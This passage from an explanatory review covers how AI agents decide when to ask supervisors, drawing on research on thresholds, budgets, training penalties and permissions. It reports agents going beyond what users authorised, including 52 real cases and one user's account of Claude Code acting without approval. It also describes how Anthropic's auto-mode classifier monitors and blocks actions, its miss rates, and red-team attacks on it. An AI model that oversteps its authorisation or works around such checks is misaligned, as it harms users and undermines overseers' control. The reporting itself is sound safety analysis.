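The estimate is exact in cases like this one and whenever at most two facts are missing. If agents still have work to do but no search can succeed, PCP costs at most twice the minimum. Wang and colleagues have no such guarantee for every case where searching is still useful, so they tested those cases by calculation.

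The study compared PCP with four other policies on 864 sets of three or four simulated tasks. One policy, called the singleton policy, plans for each agent as if that agent had its own supervisor.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Largest cost above the minimum | PCP's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
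| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

The singleton policy achieves nearly all of PCP's 18% to 31% savings over the three simple rules, even though it ignores how one agent's question affects the others. With three or four tasks, most of the benefit therefore comes from deciding sensibly whether each agent should search, work or ask, rather than from coordinating the agents.

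Coordination matters more in larger groups. In a separate set of simulations, PCP's average saving over the singleton policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The saving came mostly from searching more and asking less. The singleton policy accounts only for a search's effect on the agent that makes it, but a successful search also frees the supervisor for the other agents.

PCP needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the supervisor is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the minimum, but the worst case was 10.3% above it. The worst case occurred when the estimate of the supervisor's availability was 0.2 too low, and with that error the singleton policy did slightly better than PCP on average. A calendar that wrongly shows the supervisor in meetings all day could cause this error.

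### A small test with language models

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver in time, without knowing the delivery deadline. Its independent work was to extract the current quotes from a list that included outdated ones and calculate the full cost of each. A search returned six documents, mostly decoys such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the supervisor and always gave the correct deadline.

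The researchers ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. In the two settings compared here, search costs were high. When the supervisor was always available, PCP, the singleton policy and always asking had exactly the same cost. When the supervisor was available only a quarter of the time, PCP's average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 for the other two, and it asked 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0.

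In that setting, PCP saved an average of 11.2% per set compared with the singleton policy, but the standard deviation was 27.2%. With ten sets, the standard error is about 8.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain much of the result. The mathematical model's predicted saving of 9.4% is better evidence.

The agents extracted every quote correctly, recognised the required limit in all 91 successful searches, and rejected all 276 sets of documents that didn't contain it. The test therefore shows that the policy can direct real language models on tasks that are easy for them, but not what happens when an agent mistakes a draft for the approved requirement and withdraws its question.

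The larger limitation is that agents in this model never act on a guess. In the coding task, guessing is the best choice at the 15 safe points, but these agents would have to search for the answers or ask. Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct, that the supervisor answers one question at a time, and that the supervisor's availability in one period doesn't affect their availability in the next. Real supervisors tend to answer several questions in one sitting and then leave, so it would be worth having questions ready when they arrive.

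The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents keep working and searching after they ask a question, and that they be able to withdraw questions they have since answered themselves. They also recommend using one system to coordinate questions from all the agents that share a supervisor. Anthropic's developer kit makes an agent halt until it gets a reply, so the agent can't keep working or searching while it waits.

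### Sharing operators among robots

Research on robot fleets offers simpler ways to divide an operator's attention. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robots to assist as a restless bandit problem. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards. It is restless when the options keep changing while unattended, as robots do.

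A standard solution is the Whittle index, which is based on a hypothetical charge for the operator's attention. A robot's index is the charge at which helping it now would be just as good as leaving it alone. The operator helps the robots with the highest indices. Each index depends on only one robot, so adding robots doesn't make the calculation much harder.

Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of separate score, or index, can't always be best in their model. Their model differs in that its agents can find the answer and stop needing help, even after asking. Reversals were rare in their tests, so an index is still a reasonable choice for a large fleet.

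Wang and colleagues describe two other methods that take different information into account when allocating help. One, by Cai and others, schedules help in advance when the time each job takes is known, both with and without a person's assistance. This suits a warehouse with predictable jobs. In the other, by Costen and others, robots bid for an operator whose skill is uncertain, and the system weighs the immediate benefit of the help against what it would learn about the operator. This suits a team whose members are good at different things.

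*Fleet-DAgger* (2022), from the University of California, Berkeley, is about robot fleets that learn from their human supervisors. Because the robots learn, helping one can prevent later requests from others. The same is true of software agents that share answers. At a safe point in the coding task, an answer is worth 3 minutes to one agent, too little to justify a 5-minute interruption. If ten agents will reach the same point and can all use the answer, it is worth 30 minutes. A wrong answer would then cause ten mistakes instead of one, so the supervisor should know how many agents will rely on the answer.

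## Thresholds, budgets and training that limit questions

To follow the rule for when to ask, an agent has to estimate the value of each answer and the burden of asking for it. Developers often limit questions in simpler ways. With a confidence threshold, the agent asks whenever it is too unsure, which controls the rate of mistakes but not the number of questions. With a question budget, the agent can ask only a fixed number of questions, so its rate of mistakes varies. Developers can also train an agent with a penalty for asking, so that it learns which questions are worth asking despite the penalty.

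### A threshold set from past cases

A language model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so it is hard to know where to put a threshold. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set it from past cases, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Their system, KnowNo, controls robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The system works as follows:

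1. Developers collect past cases, 400 in the experiments, and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each case, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
3. The model picks an option by its letter. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
4. The developers set a cut-off that the correct option passes in nearly all the past cases.
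5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that passes the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose among those that remain.

For a target of 85% with 400 cases, the cut-off is the 341st highest score given to a correct option, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose that score is 0.08. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both scores are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If it gives them 0.94 and 0.04, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

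An unlucky sample of 400 cases could leave the true rate at about 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore set the cut-off slightly lower, which lets more options pass, so they can be 99% confident of reaching the target.

The cut-off also needs adjusting for long tasks. If a robot had an independent 85% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it would get through ten steps without a mistake only about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the correct option received at any step. This lowers the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

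### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees a minimum overall success rate on new tasks of the same kind as the past cases, but not for each type of task among them. If a tenth of the tasks are unusual, a robot could fail all of those and still meet an 85% target by succeeding at 94.4% of the others.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of cases. If one in ten replies had been wrong, the rate of correct plans could have fallen by up to 6.7 points, to about 80%.

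The guarantee does not limit the number of questions, so the method makes up for a weaker model by using more of the supervisor's time. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose to 86% of cases.

In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. Using conformal prediction with a target success rate of 75%, it made every choice correctly in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their total score passed a fixed level, asked at 72% of steps to reach the same success rate.

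If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, KnowNo minimises the average number of options that remain, not the number of questions. A method that always leaves two options has a lower average than one that leaves one option half the time and four the other half, but it asks twice as often. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work could minimise the number of interventions directly.

A guarantee of success can also require more questions than are worth asking. In the coding task, an agent that asks only at the 5 doubtful points has a 46% chance (0.95^15) of guessing correctly at all 15 safe points. To finish 85% of tasks without a wrong guess, it could guess at only 3 points and would have to ask about the other 17. That would lose 94 minutes on average instead of 70, because one wrong date format counts as a failed task under that target.

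**Changed conditions** break the guarantee without warning. Suppose the correct option passes the cut-off in 95% of an agent's usual tasks but in only 50% of tasks from a new customer. When half the work comes from that customer, the success rate falls to 72.5%. The agent may find only one option above the cut-off and act on it without asking the questions that would reveal the problem. Developers can recalibrate, but labelling 400 cases of several steps each took Ren and colleagues about four hours. A supervisor in the coding task would spend that long on 48 questions, so recalibration is worthwhile only for an agent that will do a lot of similar work.

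Later methods use more than the model's confidence. *LBAP* (2024), which describes KnowNo as a basic baseline, also factors in whether an action is feasible. This could keep the robot from asking about a bowl it can't reach. But a threshold still doesn't change with the stakes, as in Dong and colleagues' tests, unless someone sets a different one for each kind of mistake.

### Separate thresholds for calling and releasing a person

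When a robot that learns by imitating a person's demonstrations gets into difficulty, the person takes over the controls for a while. These handovers interrupt the person in the same way that clarification questions do.

SafeDAgger calls the person when it predicts that the robot's next action would differ too much from the person's. It uses the same threshold to return control to the robot, so control passes rapidly back and forth when the predicted difference hovers around that threshold. *LazyDAgger*, a later method (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), reduces this switching by returning control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the person is in control, it measures the difference by comparing the person's actions with those the robot would have taken, rather than predicting it.

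Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs, each taking one unit of time. Someone who takes over 10 times for 2 actions each spends 20L + 20 units. Taking over twice for 10 actions each takes only 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as 5 actions, that is 120 units compared with 40.

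In the main physical experiment, a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and SafeDAgger in 2, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Over the ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, and SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. The burdens are equal when

21L + 43 = 53L + 34

or L ≈ 0.28. LazyDAgger was therefore less of a burden if a switch took longer than about a quarter of one action. In three simulations of walking robots, where another program played the supervisor, it reduced switches by 46% to 79%. In two of them, though, it reduced the total burden only if a switch took longer than 4.3 or 7.6 actions.

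Both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth happened because the robot didn't call for help when it needed it. The lower threshold for release can't prevent such failures, because it takes effect only after the person has taken over.

A software agent could use the same idea. Once it has interrupted the supervisor to ask about closed accounts, it could keep asking until it is clearly confident, rather than stop when it is barely confident enough and interrupt the supervisor again ten minutes later.

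### Setting the thresholds from a budget

Thresholds are hard to choose by hand, and a supervisor may find it easier to say how often they can help. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the supervisor sets a target rate of help, such as 1% of time steps, and the software works out the thresholds.

The robot calls for help when either of two measures, novelty or risk, exceeds its threshold. Novelty is how much several copies of the robot's control program, trained on different samples of the demonstrations, disagree about what to do. Risk is the estimated chance of not completing the task. For a target call rate of 1%, each threshold is the level that the measure exceeded in 1% of the situations the robot has already met. Since either measure can trigger a call, the total can exceed the target. In the main experiment, novelty triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risk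 in 0.79%, for a total close to 2%.

In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table compares four ways of deciding when the person should take over during training. The averages cover only successful attempts.

| Method | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes in 100 later attempts without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
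| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| The person watches and decides | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least and trained the best robot, but each takeover lasted much longer. Per attempt, it required 0.58 fewer takeovers than LazyDAgger but 30.4 more human actions. It therefore reduced the person's burden only if the two switches in a takeover together took longer than about 52 actions, which is a long time in a task limited to 175 steps.

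The results were better when people had something else to do. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game that required concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants matched 33.0 pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs with LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also needed fewer interruptions (7.9 compared with 10.0) and fewer human actions (179 compared with 220), but participants using it still spent about half of the 350 time steps controlling robots.

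A budget of this kind doesn't reflect how well the robot performs. Some situations are always in the riskiest 1% it has met, whether it handles nearly all situations well or fails in half of them. If a supervisor sets the target too low, the robot doesn't ask for help when it needs it, and if the target is too high, the robot makes unnecessary calls. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the target over time, for example by lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available.

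### Counting questions or counting minutes

In the coding task, a limit of five separate questions allows the best policy, which loses 70 minutes on average. With a limit of three, the agent must guess at two doubtful points, and the average loss rises to 96 minutes. If it uses its three questions on the first three points it meets, the loss is about 130 minutes, hardly better than never asking. With a limit of ten, an agent that uses all ten loses 80 minutes. A limit is therefore safer when it is generous and the agent doesn't treat it as a quota.

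A cap on the number of questions is easy to check, but it encourages the agent to combine several questions into one or to ask broad questions that take a long time to answer. A cap on the supervisor's time avoids this and encourages the agent to send questions together. In the 25 minutes it takes to answer five separate questions, a supervisor could answer 11 that arrived together. However, the agent has to predict how long each answer will take, and it can't observe how long the supervisor needs to get back into other work.

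Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their agent one word budget for itself and another for the user. When users could correct its answers, the agent needed two to four questions and corrections in total and stayed well within both budgets. But counting words is a compromise because it leaves out the work needed to answer. A supervisor may have to read forty pages to answer "no" to the five-word question "Does the contract allow this?"

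*Ask When It Pays* (2026), a study of robots searching for a particular object, sets a fixed penalty for each type of question instead. A robot that fails scores zero, and one that succeeds scores exp(−Σwn), where n is the number of questions of each type and w is the penalty for that type. With a penalty of 0.1, one question reduces a perfect score to 0.90, two to 0.82 and three to 0.74. The researchers set the penalties in advance so that nobody can later lower the penalty for a question that happened to help. Each further question reduces the score by slightly less than the one before, but the reduction should grow if supervisors become less careful as questions accumulate.

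### When few questions make disaster nearly certain

A question budget becomes dangerous when one mistake can do permanent damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and must either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

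They first prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. This is partly because small risks compound. If an agent asks in only 100 of 10,000 situations and each of the others carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is 0.999^9,900, or about 0.005%.

The second result is more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both aims as the series gets longer, under these assumptions:

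- The mentor follows a fixed policy.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. The paper calls this local generalisation.
- The agent knows what kind of policy the mentor has, and that kind is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are not permanent.

The third assumption has two versions. In the stricter one, a learner that sees the right answer after each mistake must make only a limited number of mistakes while learning the policy, even if an opponent chooses the situations. The other allows more kinds of policy, but the situations must not be concentrated on a few difficult cases.

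Suppose a mentor permits the deletion of any file below a certain size. If the mentor has approved 10 gigabytes and refused 12, the agent needs to ask only about files between those sizes, and each answer narrows the gap. If file sizes vary widely, fewer files fall in the gap as it narrows. An opponent who kept choosing sizes in the gap could keep the agent asking, so this example needs the second version of the assumption.

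The total number of questions may still grow without limit. An agent that asks 100 questions in its first 10,000 situations and 1,000 in its first million has cut its average rate from 1% to 0.1%, but has asked ten times as many questions. A real supervisor also changes priorities and gets tired, so the mentor's policy isn't fixed. The theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be as unsafe as its mentor.

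The question budget can shrink for familiar kinds of decision if the agent remembers earlier answers. It should still let the agent ask about an irreversible action unlike any it has seen the supervisor take.

### Why preference training can favour answering

Many language models ask too few questions even without a budget, possibly because of their training. In preference training, people compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues argued in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that this discourages questions because people usually judge one reply at a time.

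Suppose a rater would give an immediate answer 0.6 and a clarifying question only 0.2, because the question doesn't help yet, but asking it would lead to an answer rated 0.95. A rater who sees only the first reply prefers the immediate answer, so a model trained on these ratings learns to guess. Raters may also misjudge what the user wanted, or like long answers more than users do.

Herlihy and colleagues classified 600 real requests to chatbots and found that over 23% left out something essential. GPT-4, then a leading model, asked more often when requests were vaguer, but at every level of vagueness it was much more likely to answer directly. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare GPT-4 with a version that had no preference training. A simple instruction to clarify when appropriate made the model ask more, so it was able to ask more often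 than it did by default.

### Charging for the user's effort

Training can also correct this tendency if the reward covers the whole task and penalizes the user's effort. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten precise software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user who knew the full request then answered the agent's questions and rated each one as low effort if the full request contained the answer, medium effort if the user had to say "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have had to investigate.

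The agent earned a reward for completing the task, plus 0.05 if all its questions took low effort. It lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It also gained or lost points depending on whether it followed the user's preferences, such as receiving only one question at a time.

In one test, the agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing. Training on task success alone raised its score from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, and 42% of sessions took only low effort. Training with all the rewards raised the score to 56.3, and 76% of sessions took only low effort, so penalizing effort improved the questions while lowering the score by only half a point. The agent also learned to ask about every vague request but seldom about precise ones.

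When the agent also had to repair the software, its success rate on 100 vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%, and its questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per task. If the whole gain came from the additional questions, each additional success took about 24 of them, or two hours of the supervisor's time at 5 minutes per question.

Sun and colleagues also tested the agent with 33 programmers. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the models without this training, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They gave it an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training. But it solved only 71% of the problems, up from 70%. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other models, so training with a simulated user had not taught it which questions real people find hard to answer. Participants complained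 of generic and repeated questions, even though they could see the full problem description and the correct repair, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

### Whether the penalty suppresses needed questions

Preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues show how the charges affect the number of questions. Their results are in the table's first two columns of numbers. The last column applies the same pattern to the coding task, assuming that the agent trained without charges asks about all 5 doubtful points, and that "good" questions are about doubtful points and the rest about safe ones.

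| Reward | Questions | Good questions | Minutes lost in the coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 79 |
| Charge only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 116 |
| Charge and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 108 |

The charge removed 96% of the poor questions but also 70% of the good ones. The share of good questions rose from 51% to 90%, but in the coding task the agent would lose more time than before. The bonus brought back only some of the good questions.

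This illustration is probably too pessimistic about the trained agent. A "good" question here seems to be one that is easy to answer, whether or not the agent needed the answer, and the penalties hardly affected success in the function-finding test. They could do more harm in work where the important questions are hard to answer. A supervisor may need an hour to find out whether the law requires a company to keep old invoices, and a penalty worth half a completed task would discourage the agent from asking.

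Later methods calculate the penalty in different ways. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) bases it on the number of user turns and the length of both sides' messages, but caps it at 0.01 for the whole conversation, where full success is worth 1. A penalty this small is unlikely to suppress a needed question, but it also gives the agent little reason to save the supervisor's time. Even 100 minutes of answers would be worthwhile if they raised the chance of success by more than one percentage point. The benchmark *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes the length of the agent's messages and any redundant questions. The length penalty is therefore small for a short question, even one that requires a long answer.

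The timing of the reward matters too. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards helpful and efficient questions only when the final answer is correct. This avoids rewarding misleading reasoning, but an agent that asks the right question and then makes an unrelated mistake gets no credit for asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it gains. An attempt without questions earns no such reward, so this reward alone can't teach an agent that has stopped asking to start again.

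*CLEAT* (2026) comes closest to the value of information. During training, it compares the results of asking and of proceeding from the same point in a task, with the same hidden goal. Both results include any penalty the task sets for interaction. If asking about the invoices averages 0.90 after penalties and guessing averages 0.75, the agent should learn to ask. This requires a simulator that can replay the task from the same point many times, and the comparison is only as realistic as the simulated user and the penalties.

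Developers can check whether a penalty for asking suppresses necessary questions by testing the agent before and after they add it, on tasks with a known list of missing facts, such as those in HiL-Bench. They should look at recall separately, because Ask-F1 can rise while recall falls. An agent that goes from 80% recall and 40% precision to 50% recall and 90% precision improves its Ask-F1 from 53% to 64%, but it misses half of the facts it needs instead of a fifth.

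## Permissions given in advance and automated reviewers

Budgets and penalties make an agent ask less, but they don't fill the gaps in its instructions. A supervisor can also settle an issue before the agent reaches it, or let another program decide whether the agent may go ahead. Both approaches replace permission requests more easily than they replace clarification questions.

### Settling a question in advance

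A standing permission is consent given in advance to a class of actions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's guidance for its models, in which the agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking but must stop if there is a problem with the bank details. A new account number, for instance, could be a sign of fraud, which the user probably didn't have in mind when giving permission.

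Suppose a supervisor gives an agent advance permission to pay invoices of up to $5,000. If 30 such invoices arrive each month and each request would take the supervisor 5 minutes, the permission saves 150 minutes a month and might take 10 minutes to write. The $5,000 ceiling limits the loss from any one payment, but 30 payments of $4,900 come to $147,000. A careful supervisor would therefore add a limit on the monthly total and an expiry date.

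A supervisor can also put the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment where its mistakes do little harm. If the agent deletes the wrong table in a copy of the database, the supervisor can restore the copy, so a 5-minute permission request isn't worth making. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

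A sandbox gives the agent no information about what the supervisor wants. If the agent in the coding task wrongly leaves out the invoices of closed accounts, fixing the program takes 60 minutes whether or not the agent wrote it in a sandbox. Written preferences, such as "keep customer records unless I say otherwise", help more here. If half an hour of writing settles 3 of the 5 doubtful points in every similar task, it saves 15 minutes of questions each time, and the supervisor recovers the half hour after two tasks.

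### Developers' guidance on when to pause

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which gives general guidance for its models, required an agent to agree with its user on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the agent may do, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent lists the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. This exchange replaces a separate question about each booking. OpenAI warned against making the scope too narrow, because asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything.

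Under the same version, agents were to prefer steps they could reverse, such as archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and to back up data before taking a step they couldn't reverse. An agent unsure of the user's goals was to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. On small matters, it was to assume the user had the preferences of an average, reasonable person and avoid trivial questions.

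OpenAI has since revised the document several times, including a reorganisation on 29 October 2026. Clubic reports that this version keeps the London example and that the agent may not exceed the agreed limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports clearer guidance on authorisation and a new passage on supporting human oversight and correction. It also gives an example of how an agent can avoid a question when comparing job offers. The model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states that assumption and lets the user correct it.

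In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi notes that the new version also moves the rule on side effects from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, which users can override explicitly. The blogger regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but considers clear rules most useful where errors are so serious that people need to predict what the model will do. By that reasoning, an agent should use its judgment about a reversible choice and follow a firm rule before an irreversible one. The constitution's highest priority is that the model not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. This differs from requiring an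 agent to ask questions, because an agent can work for hours without asking any and still stop when someone tells it to.

OpenAI's approach helps a supervisor who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, because both sides know beforehand when the agent will wait. Anthropic's is better suited to situations nobody listed. Neither document is a guarantee, since both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that acknowledgement for the October version of OpenAI's guidelines.

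Instructions built into a product can matter more than either document. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept starting work without approval. When asked why, the agent displayed an instruction stating that the user was not watching and could not answer questions mid-task. This is one user's experience, and an agent can misreport its own instructions. Such an instruction would suit an overnight job, but if the report is accurate, it was wrong about Milco, who was available to answer questions.

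### Approval or veto

Under management by consent, the agent acts only after the supervisor approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action in time. If the supervisor doesn't respond, work stops under management by consent but continues under management by exception.

Suppose a planned action has a probability q of being wrong, and a wrong action wastes L minutes. The supervisor catches a fraction a of wrong actions when asked to approve them, and a fraction v when able to veto them. If approval delays the agent by d minutes, consent is the better choice when

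(a − v)qL > d

With q at 0.05, L at 60 and d at 10, the left side is at most 3, so management by exception is better however carefully the supervisor reads. If a mistake would waste 6,000 minutes, consent is better when it lets the supervisor catch at least 3.4 percentage points more of the wrong actions. But a supervisor who approves everything by habit catches no more wrong actions by consent than by veto, so the delay has no benefit.

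In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, management by exception reduced the effect of waiting on how many aircraft one person could control, but didn't remove it, because an operator has to notice a problem before acting on it. This result concerns waiting, not wrong attacks, so it doesn't show whether management by exception is safer.

Silence doesn't always mean agreement, as the Electric Elves showed when they cancelled the research meeting. A veto is useful only if the supervisor sees the notice and has enough time to react.

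### How auto mode reviews actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another. The classifier doesn't check everything:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
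- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
- The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the starting of other agents.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence it towards a bad decision. A fast first stage leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about that action more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

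The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method instead of working around the block. It can also ask the user to approve the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends.

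At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked twenty times, and three independent wrong blocks in a row would be extremely rare. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps attempting something risky, or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake about what the user allows. A person is well placed to resolve either problem.

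### The test, the flagged sessions and the extra output

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode, an automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, so an inattentive person adds almost nothing as a second reviewer.

The commands in this test were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to recognise than the 52 real cases, of which the earlier version of the classifier caught 83%. The 89% also does not measure needless blocks, since a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

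Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Actions that caused serious harm without an explicit request occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

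These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual and auto mode sessions its system flagged. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the auto mode ones. Auto mode looks safer overall only if its sessions were flagged less than 2.6 times as often.

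Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An agent has more chances to do serious harm in such sessions, whether a person or an automated reviewer checks its actions. But auto mode sessions may each contain more work, and if so, a per-session comparison would understate auto mode's safety.

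The same problem affects the claim that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The people who adopted auto mode while it was optional were probably keen users of agents. If they already submitted 10 a week while their colleagues submitted 8, the whole difference existed before they switched. Someone also has to review the extra pull requests, and the figure doesn't show how many were worth accepting.

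Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This is the most direct evidence that auto mode saves supervisors' attention, although it doesn't show how many of the avoided interruptions would have been useful.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, but the company did hire Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks Apollo had kept secret, so the gains weren't limited to examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where agents do nothing so malicious unprompted.

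The results may not carry over to other products either. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the August data cover only Claude Code.

### Permissions that remove review

Whether auto mode makes a user safer depends on what it replaces. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules is unclear. Depending on which it is, about half or about a quarter of active users had given up most of the review that manual approval was supposed to provide.

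A rule that lets an agent run any Python program permits almost any action, because a program can delete files, send data or change settings. Users may have thought of such a rule as a small convenience. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off.

Auto mode suspends these broad rules, so it adds a review that many users no longer had. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request properly. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

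### Acting, asking or refusing

A classifier that can only allow or block actions treats a doubtful action like a harmful one. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose between executing an action, asking the user about it and refusing it. If an agent is about to change a customer's record but two customers have the same name, asking is better than executing or refusing the change.

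The model estimates a probability for each choice. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of executing, p(E), and asking, p(A), and executes when

p(E) / (p(E) + p(A)) ≥ τ

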